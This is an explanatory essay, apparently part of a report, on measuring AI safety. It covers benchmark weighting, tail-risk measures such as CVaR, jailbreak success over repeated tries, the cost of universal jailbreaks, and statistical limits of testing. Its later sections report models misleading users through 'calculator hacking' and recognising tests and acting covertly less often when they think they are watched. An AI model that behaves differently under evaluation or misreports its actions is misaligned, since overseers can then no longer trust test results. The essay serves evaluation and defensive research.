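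The results of these analyses also depend on which models are included. A pool that runs from tiny models to the largest will usually produce high correlations, because the weakest models do badly at almost everything. The correlations may be much lower among the three good systems on a buyer's shortlist, which are the ones she needs the score to compare.

Agreement between tests does not put different harms on one scale. If every model failed exactly ten times as often on insults as on nerve agents, the two results would be perfectly correlated, and one test would be enough to rank the models. But it would still be unclear how many failures on insults are as bad as one on nerve agents, or whether even the best model was safe enough to release.

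### Safety or general ability?

Some safety tests may fit on one scale because they measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, extracted a general capability score from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated its correlation with results on many safety benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose closely with capability, while scores on some measures of bias hardly did. More capable models were rated more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues feared that developers would present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, and recommended safety tests whose scores do not improve with capability alone.

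Later results do not settle how far the problem extends. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and found that higher general knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. A model that was unusually knowledgeable in a particular language was no harder to attack in it. But removing the averages also removes the differences between models, which Ren and colleagues had studied, so this result does not contradict theirs.

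Size is a rough guide to ability, and larger models were safer in some comparisons but not in others. In SafeRBench, the risk exposure score fell from 62.0 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 16.7 for the 32-billion-parameter one, but it was 41.9 for the largest, with 235 billion. Gao and colleagues attribute the rise to large models tending to help even when they have detected a risk. Pal found that attack success fell steeply with size within two model families. However, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) complied with 25.4% of disguised requests, compared with 41.0% for Mixtral (47 billion).

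A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A model that answers medical questions more accurately may well give less dangerous advice, and patients benefit even if the improvement comes only from greater capability. The correlation matters when a publisher combines such tests with others and presents the total as separate from capability. A buyer who then weighs the safety index against an intelligence index would be counting capability twice.

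### Why state the weights?

Critics can fairly say that all these formulas depend on judgments that no test can supply. The best reply, already made for a comparable score, is that buyers weigh harms against each other anyway and should do so openly. Suppose the tax office picks an assistant that, per thousand conversations, leaks one fewer file than its rival but gives 50 more wrong answers. If nothing else differs, the office has treated a leak as at least 50 times as bad as a wrong answer, even if nobody wrote that down.

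Philosophers such as Joseph Raz have argued that some values are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal. Someone can choose a career in music over one in law without having measured both on one scale. An official can likewise choose between AI systems without measuring their harms on one scale. But she is choosing for thousands of taxpayers, and if she doesn't state how much weight she gives each harm, it is hard to notice when she is inconsistent. She might accept 50 extra wrong answers to prevent a leak in March, then refuse to accept ten to prevent a similar leak in June.

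People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on a ranking. Add to the uneven and even systems a third, the middling system, which is safe 97% of the time on the first three hazards and 90% on the fourth. If exposure is equal, the best system depends on how harmful a failure on the fourth hazard is, compared with a failure on any other:

| Relative harm of a failure on hazard 4 | Lowest expected loss |
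|---|---|
| Below about 0.55 | Uneven |
| About 0.55 to 2.25 | Middling |
| Above 2.25 | Even |

People who think help with weapons is ten times as bad as the other failures should choose the same system as people who think it is a million times as bad. Beside the ranking, a publisher could print the break-even points, which are the weights at which the best choice changes. Readers would then only need to decide whether their own weight is above or below each one.

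Stated weights may also show that a composite adds very little. When a failure on the fourth hazard is 100 times as harmful as a failure on any other, that hazard accounts for 97% of the even system's expected loss and 99.9% of the uneven system's. The composite then depends almost entirely on one hazard, and a reader would do better to look at the result for that hazard and how well the testers measured it.

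The people who bear the harm often have no say in the weights. An office that saves staff time through quick answers may give leaks a lower weight than the taxpayers whose files would leak would give them. It would help to state the weights in terms of concrete events, for example that one leaked file counts as much as 50 wrong answers. Most taxpayers could form an opinion about that, but few would understand a weight of 0.15 on a normalised indicator.

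## How averages hide rare and severe failures

An average can give the same score to frequent small harms and a rare disaster. Even if people agree on how many wrong answers are as bad as one leaked file, and testers know every failure rate exactly, someone still has to choose how to summarise the losses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also points out that some failures are too rare under ordinary prompts to show up in average-case tests.

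### Two systems with the same expected loss

A hypothetical assistant, Leaky, does 10 units of harm in one use out of 100. Another, Explosive, does 1,000 units of harm in one use out of 10,000. Neither does harm in any other use. Both have an expected loss of 0.1 units per use, but other summaries differ, such as the most harm done in a single use.

| Summary | Leaky | Explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.01% |
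| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value at risk at 99.5% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR at 99.99% | 10 | 1,000 |

Value at risk (VaR) at 99.5% is the smallest loss among the worst 0.5% of uses. Leaky fails in 1% of uses, so every use in its worst 0.5% causes a loss of 10 units, and its VaR is 10 units. Explosive fails so rarely that most of its worst 0.5% of uses cause no loss, so its VaR is zero no matter how much harm each failure does.

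Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the worst 1% of Explosive's uses, one use in a hundred loses 1,000 units and the rest lose nothing, so the CVaR is 10 units. In the worst 0.01%, every use loses 1,000 units, so the CVaR is 1,000 units.

In general, if a system loses *S* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, its CVaR over the worst fraction *t* of uses is

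*S* if *p* ≥ *t*, and *pS* / *t* if *p* < *t*.

The second expression is the expected loss divided by *t*, so if *t* is larger than both systems' failure rates, CVaR ranks them as expected loss does. Whoever picks *t* decides whether Leaky and Explosive tie, differ tenfold or differ a hundredfold. A publisher could print CVaR for several values of *t*, as Kaplan and Garrick drew a curve for reactors, but that would no longer be a single figure.

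With 10,000 test uses, testers can estimate CVaR at 99% by averaging the 100 largest losses. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) warns against averaging every loss at least as large as the VaR. Explosive's VaR at 99% is zero, so that method would average the losses from every use and give 0.1 instead of 10.

### Why bank regulators replaced value at risk

International rules long let banks use value at risk (VaR) to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses. Banks calculated VaR over ten days at a 99% confidence level, according to the textbook chapter *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*. A bank could expect to lose more than this amount in about one ten-day period out of 100, but the figure was the same whether the bank would then lose slightly more or go bankrupt.

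Weaknesses in the rules left banks with far too little capital against trading losses before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Revised market risk framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, listed "insufficient measurement of tail risks" among the faults. In May 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, which *BIS* (2012), a note from the law firm CMS, describes as better at capturing such risks. VaR was only part of the problem, because the old rules also let banks reduce their capital requirements by moving assets between categories.

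The final rules use expected shortfall at 97.5%. If losses follow a bell curve, this is almost the same as VaR at 99% (2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33). The change therefore matters mainly for banks whose extreme losses are larger than a bell curve would predict.

According to the Risk.net article *In-depth introduction*, regulators wanted to keep VaR for back-testing, which compares a bank's predictions with its later losses. A supervisor can check VaR by counting the days on which the bank's losses exceed it. For a 99% daily VaR, this should happen on two or three of 250 trading days. To check expected shortfall, the supervisor also has to judge whether the losses on those few days were as large as the bank predicted.

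### What coherence requires

Theorists had another objection to VaR. In the late 1990s the mathematician Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a measure of risk, and called a measure that meets them all coherent:

- If one system loses at least as much as another in every circumstance, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of 5 units raises the risk by 5.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
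- The risk of two systems together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

*Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) explains that VaR fails the last condition, subadditivity, while CVaR meets all four. Suppose a tax office runs one assistant for phone calls and another for its website. Each has a 0.4% chance per year of a breach that causes a loss of 1,000 units, and the breaches are independent. At the 99.5% level, each assistant's VaR is zero, but their combined VaR is 1,000 because the chance of at least one breach is 0.8%. The CVaR at the same level is 800 for each assistant and about 1,003 for both together, well below the 1,600 obtained by adding the separate CVaRs.

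Acerbi and Tasche give a practical reason to want subadditivity. If every branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, a regulator should be able to trust that the whole bank has enough. Readers of a safety profile need similar assurance. Suppose an assistant had an independent 0.4% chance per year of a disaster from each of 20 hazards. A profile based on VaR at 99.5% would show zero in every row, although the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 7.7%.

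However, coherence is not a reason to prefer CVaR to an average, because expected loss also meets all four conditions. The largest possible loss meets them too.

### Is a concentrated loss worse?

A defender of expected loss can argue that Leaky and Explosive are equally safe. On this view, if one disaster is worse than a hundred small harms that add up to the same amount, then the disaster's severity was set too low at 1,000 units and should be raised.

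This reply works well for an operator with many users. In a million uses, Leaky fails about 10,000 times and Explosive about 100 times, so each does about 100,000 units of harm. If the uses fail independently, Leaky's total will usually fall within 2,000 units of that figure and Explosive's within 20,000. Explosive's total is less predictable, but the difference is modest at this scale.

The uses may not fail independently, because copies of a model have the same weaknesses. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone finds a flaw in Explosive and publishes it, and that all million uses then lose 1,000 units each. The expected total loss is still 100,000 units, but the actual total is either zero or a billion. The CVaR of each use is the same as before, so an analyst has to calculate CVaR for the total loss to see the difference. Similarly, a reactor analyst has to model the whole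 site to see that one flood could damage six reactors.

An insurer with reserves of ten million units could pay for Leaky's failures every year but would go bankrupt if someone published the flaw in Explosive. The insurer therefore has good reason to care about more than the expected loss, even if it agrees with every severity on the list.

### Averages and tails in real results

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR as its main safety measure for eleven language models. Each model answered 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, two of them also among the eleven, rated each answer from 0 to 1 on each of four faults: bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliability. Each rating *h* was converted to −ln(1 − *h*), and the four results were added up. A rating of 0.5 becomes 0.69 and a rating of 0.99 becomes 4.6, so ratings near the top of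 the scale add much more to the total.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better average score than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.45 against 0.46, where lower is better. But on each model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model, Claude did worse, averaging 3.78 against Gemini's 3.50.

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages obscure worst-case behaviour, but their results support this only weakly. The average and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst outcomes, rank only one of the 55 possible pairs of models differently. Even that difference may be due to chance, since they could statistically separate only 80% of pairs, and the doubtful pairs were mostly models ranked close together. Whenever one model's CVaR was at least twice another's, its average was at least 2.8 times as high.

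The average hid little here because it already accounted for severity. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst 5% of prompts contributed more than half of the average. If the judges had only passed or failed each answer, the worst answer would have counted no more than the mildest failure, and the average would have shown much less. A failure that happens once in a million uses is also far rarer than the worst 5% of a set of prompts about bias and fairness, so the agreement between the two rankings may not extend to disasters.

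### Fifteen tries or a hundred

An average over single attempts can hide what a persistent attacker could achieve. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 14% over 15 tries and 63% over 100.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a comparison in which one attack method was allowed a single response per request and another was allowed up to 25. If each response had a 1% chance of success, that difference alone would produce success rates of 1% and 22%. A follow-up experiment allowed each method at most five responses per request.

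Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get past a model's safeguards than others. Suppose every request succeeds 1% of the time against one system, while against a second system a tenth of requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1% against both. After 100 tries at each request, 63% of requests have succeeded at least once against the first system, but only 10% against the second. The second system looks better by this measure, but it is not safer if the vulnerable tenth are the requests about nerve agents.

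Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, suggest that its defences were weaker in some cases than in others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would have been about 38% and 99%.

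*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a pattern that researchers have found in such results. If *A* is the average success rate over many prompts after *k* attempts each, then

−ln *A* ≈ *c* × *k*^(−*b*),

where *c* and *b* are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides −ln *A* by about the same number. For Claude Opus 4.5, −ln *A* is 3.06, 1.09 and 0.46, so the first tenfold increase divides it by 2.8 and the second by 2.4. That is a rough fit. With independent attempts that were all equally likely to succeed, −ln *A* would shrink far faster.

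Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises the success rate. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time on the first try and gains half a percentage point with every further try, reaching 8% on the fifteenth. The chance of at least one success in 15 tries is then 50%, compared with 14% if the rate stayed at 1%. The US standards agency NIST notes that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to particular targets.

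Cisco's report *Proprietary Problems* compares single-prompt attacks with attacks over longer conversations on 15 closed models. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it fell by 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that it fell for all three Amazon Nova models tested. More tries at the same request cannot lower the chance of eventual success, so the two tests must have differed in something besides the number of tries. Neither result can replace the other, and a plain average of the two would depend on how many tests of each kind the publisher ran.

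Attacks on different models don't succeed or fail independently. Andy Zou of Gray Swan reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025) that 15 to 50% of attacks also work on other models. This matters to anyone who uses a second model to check the first. If each model misses 1% of attacks independently, both miss 1 in 10,000. If instead 30% of the attacks that beat the first model also beat the second, both miss 30 in 10,000.

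### Gray Swan's November challenge

Participants in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest broke the models' safeguards in 2.8% of their attempts. Gray Swan counts each message from a participant as an attempt, so one conversation may contain many attempts.

The overall attack success rate of 2.8% is a poor guide to the models at either extreme. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 messages to Terra or six to Nemotron.

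The average success rate of 2.8% per message also hides large differences between participants. They sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and someone who sent that many would be almost certain to succeed at least once if every message had a 2.8% chance. Yet only about a quarter of them succeeded at all, and those who did averaged 133 successes. Some of the others may have given up early, since a person who sends only ten messages, each with a 2.8% chance, has a 75% chance of no success. The totals don't show how much of the difference was due to persistence or skill.

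In a similar contest in spring 2025, participants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The lower rate in 2026 is only weak evidence that safeguards have improved, because the models and participants were different.

### How much it costs to find a general bypass

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which opened in July 2026, ranks models by how much FAR.AI estimates an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

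FAR.AI needed only $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and $24 to find one that worked for cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one with the same method.

The four models cost an average of more than $7,000 to attack, but an attacker who can choose among them needs only $58. FAR.AI therefore argues that the group's safety depends greatly on its weakest member. This gives a regulator good reason to look at the minimum. A tax office choosing one of the four needs the figure for that model, because Grok's weakness does not make Claude more likely to leak the office's files.

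If every model's safeguards can eventually be broken, the effort required is more informative than whether they broke. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who tests safeguards with several AI developers, reports that his team broke the safeguards of every frontier model, although newer safeguards made this much harder. A pass-or-fail score would give all those models the same result and hide the progress.

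The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, and it depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If FAR.AI had searched twice as long and still found nothing, the same model's limit would presumably be about twice as high. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and based its main figures on attackers who make little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Others have reported bypasses of the two models that did best. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and an alleged, narrower one for Claude Fable 5. These reports don't contradict FAR.AI's results, which covered a particular set of attacks and counted only those that worked on most requests in a domain. But a buyer who concluded from those results that neither model could be bypassed would have been wrong about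 at least one of them.

### Scoring a system by its worst result

Evaluators can also look for the worst result within a single response. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had judges rate responses on 20 safety principles, from 1 for no real concern to 5 for a severe violation. A response rated 5 on one principle and 1 on the other 19 averages 1.2, as does a response rated 2 on four principles and 1 on the rest. Their highest ratings, 5 and 2, distinguish the dangerous response from the slightly careless one. Li and colleagues treat a highest rating of 4 or more as a serious failure.

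Li and colleagues rated the final answers and written reasoning of 15 models. The reasoning had a higher average severity than the answers for every model, but the largest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.028 points. A gap of that size could arise if about one response in seven had reasoning that was four points worse than the answer on one principle. It could also arise if more than half had reasoning that was one point worse on one principle and none was seriously unsafe. These cases can't be distinguished from the average alone, so Li and colleagues also report the serious failures, which they describe as sparse but high-impact.

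A model can also give both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that safety tests focus on finding the prompts that cause harm and neglect the rare harmful answers that any prompt might produce. Scoring the worst of many answers to each prompt addresses this, and Chouldechova and colleagues did so with 50 answers per prompt.

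The main objection to worst-case scores is that they are noisy. Suppose two identical systems give a severe answer to one prompt in 1,000, and testers send each system 1,000 prompts. Each system has a 37% chance of giving no severe answers, so there is a 46% chance that only one of them gets a bad worst-case score.

Scores based on a system's worst answer penalise systems that are tested more thoroughly. A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of a clean result over 100 prompts, but almost none over 10,000. A careful developer that published the worst answer from a million tests would therefore look worse than a careless one that stopped after a hundred.

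Scoring by the worst category has a similar bias. If a system is 95% safe in each of twelve categories and testers send 100 prompts in each, its lowest category score will average about 91%, because the lowest of twelve noisy results is usually too low. Splitting the same hazards into more categories would lower that score further.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by fixing the number of prompts, tries and categories in advance, so that every system gets the same amount of testing. They can also report the average of the worst 5% of results instead of only the worst one. Unlike the worst result, this average does not keep getting worse as testers send more prompts of the same kind.

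A worst-case score is still useful if readers know how hard the testers searched, because an attacker will not stop where the testers did. If an ordinary taxpayer could trigger a leak by accident, the tax office needs to know how often this happens in normal conversations and how much harm it does. When someone has to provoke the leak, it is more useful to know how much time, money and skill the attacker needs.

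## Whether tests can reach the rare failures

A test with no failures can't show that the failure rate is zero, only that it is probably below some limit. If a tax office runs 1,000 ordinary conversations through an assistant and no files leak, the assistant may never leak a file. But it may also leak one in every 500 conversations on average, since an assistant with that rate would still have no leaks in 1,000 conversations about one time in seven.

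### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p* and the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

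*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the rule of three, if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, they would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Tests, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
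| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,489 | 1 in 1,160 | 860 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The third row uses the size of the DiagSafe benchmark. The clean result is hypothetical, because all 11 models that Li and colleagues tested on DiagSafe gave some unsafe responses. A clean result in one DiagSafe category, which has about 100 prompts, would show only that the rate of unsafe responses is below 3%.

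A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 in a million.

All these bounds assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,489 prompts were rewordings of 100 requests, and the system treated all versions of a request alike, the bound would be 3%. Suppose instead that 1% of real requests are of a kind that the benchmark doesn't include. The system might fail on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1% even though it passed every test.

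### The argument from aircraft and cars

Software engineers had this problem long before chatbots. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft. A typical requirement was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of such a program would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

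Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

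Reactor engineers have few accidents to count, so they estimate the chance of one from how often parts fail. Butler and Finelli doubted that software engineers could do the same by having several separately written programs vote on each output. The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and no practical amount of testing can establish that when failures are so rare.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are fairly modest. In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini had explained why a good record supports so little. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another *s* hours is

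*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

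Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a software reliability figure helps engineers show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. He thinks such a figure is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once. If each answer takes ten seconds (an invented figure), 1,000 copies can answer three million prompts in just over eight hours. Even three billion prompts, enough for a bound of one in a billion, would take about a year. Agents are slower. If each task takes five hours, the same 1,000 copies need 20 months for three million tasks. For short answers, computing time isn't the main obstacle to a bound of one in a million, since a person or an automated system also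 has to judge whether each of the three million answers was safe.

### When the judge errs more often than the system

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one system gives unsafe responses 0.1% of the time and another 0.01%, the judge will flag about 1.09% of the first system's responses and 1.01% of the second's. The first system gives unsafe responses ten times as often, but its flagged rate is less than 10% higher.

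More tests help only up to a point. To have an 80% chance of telling the two systems apart, testers would have to send each of them about 250,000 prompts, compared with roughly 10,000 if the judge were perfect. If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them with

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are again the shares of unsafe and safe responses that the judge flags. But if FPR is really 1.05% and the testers think it is 1%, they will estimate 0.1% for a system whose true rate is 0.04%. To pin down a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on nearly four million safe responses.

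Actual judges are less accurate than the one in this example, or at least nobody has checked them closely enough to know whether they match it. DiagSafe's judge disagreed with people on 11 of 236 responses, and it was the best of those that Li and colleagues compared. They also cite earlier work in which switching judges changed attack success rates by nearly 30 percentage points.

A better method is to have people recheck everything the judge flags. With three million responses and 1% false alarms, they would have about 30,000 to read, which a large company could afford. This gets rid of the false alarms but not of the failures that the judge missed. If no failures remain after the recheck, the bound is

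3 / (*n* × TPR),

so a judge that misses half of the unsafe responses doubles it. Testers can't easily measure TPR for the rarest failures, because they have few or no examples to try on the judge. Its value may be close to zero for a kind of failure that the judge's instructions don't mention, and then a clean result means almost nothing.

### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can estimate how likely a prompt is to cause a failure, even if it didn't cause one the first time, by sending it many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt draws out a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among far more prompts.

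The method gives each prompt with elicitation probability *p* the score −ln(−ln *p*). Among the most dangerous prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the most dangerous one produces instructions for a poison once in 10,000 tries, and the tenth most dangerous does so once in a million. If *p* is the probability of getting the instructions, the values of −ln *p* are 9.2 and 13.8. Moving from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% therefore divides −ln *p* by 1.5. If that pattern continues, two more tenfold steps bring it down to 4.1. The testers, who may never have seen a harmful answer, can then forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the instructions about 1.7% of the time, which is a serious weakness.

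Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far out. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

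Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They did not test forecasts across more than three orders of magnitude, or against attackers who adapt to the model.

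They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used a game where a model must keep a password secret, and made 0.32% of the prompts much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of the strong attacks, and a line fitted to the weak attacks is little help in predicting the results of the strong ones. A set of 891 later prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one strong attack.

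The method also did badly on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

One proposed solution is to train the model until its worst failures are easier to predict. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

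Other researchers have made it cheaper to estimate the chance of a rare answer to a single prompt. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* starts by altering a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it. Testers sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 100 of 500 samples, and each of those answers was 2,000 times less likely from the original. The estimate for the original is

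(100 / 500) × (1 / 2,000) = 1 in 10,000.

With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would probably contain no harmful ones. In tests on five small open models, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also still depends on the judge.

The same study gives a reason to distrust a result on any one prompt. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of answering a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Among 25 rewordings of the request, none meant as an attack, the highest chance was 1.5 in 1,000.

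*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method that works without access to the model's weights. It finds the worst fraction of a set of prompts, searches near those for worse ones, and multiplies the fractions. If a tenth of prompts pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and 30% of those pass a third, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The researchers needed as few as 200 tests. But they studied overlong and repetitive answers, using prompts that a computer assembled from fragments of words. They therefore warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

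### Tests drawn from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by building them from users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and later compared the rates with those after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

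The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. It was right 92% of the time on the categories where both methods applied, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts. But the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

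Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They expected 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they think engineers can largely fix those differences.

The simulation is likely to miss failures that are rare relative to its sample size. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will ask once a model can do something new.

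### Failures that nobody listed

The misbehaviour that OpenAI underestimated is called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a benchmark written before then is unlikely to have included it. Testers could have run three million prompts with a perfect judge for every listed hazard and reported no failures, while the model misled users in a way nobody was looking for.

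Most benchmarks are open to this objection. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only known risks that the designers defined in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of expected risks. Five test problems that are well documented in machine-learning research but rarely tested as safety issues, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two are designed to find risks that nobody foresaw. The designers of just 72 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

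A benchmark that compares systems needs fixed questions, so the figure of 170 is not a flaw in itself. The problem arises when a reader mistakes a bound on the listed failures for a bound on all failures. OpenAI's simulation partly addresses this, because an automated audit also searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. But that was one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rare one.

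### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the right hazard can mislead if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It correctly classified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests, but it also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for evaluations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a record came from a test.

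A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. But in tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, it reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating it in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. In the simulated conversations, the rates on every measure of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so drawing tests from real conversations seems to reduce this awareness considerably.

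These figures show whether models recognise a test, not how much their behaviour changes when they do. Bronson Schoen and colleagues provided some evidence on that in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found that models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they did not.

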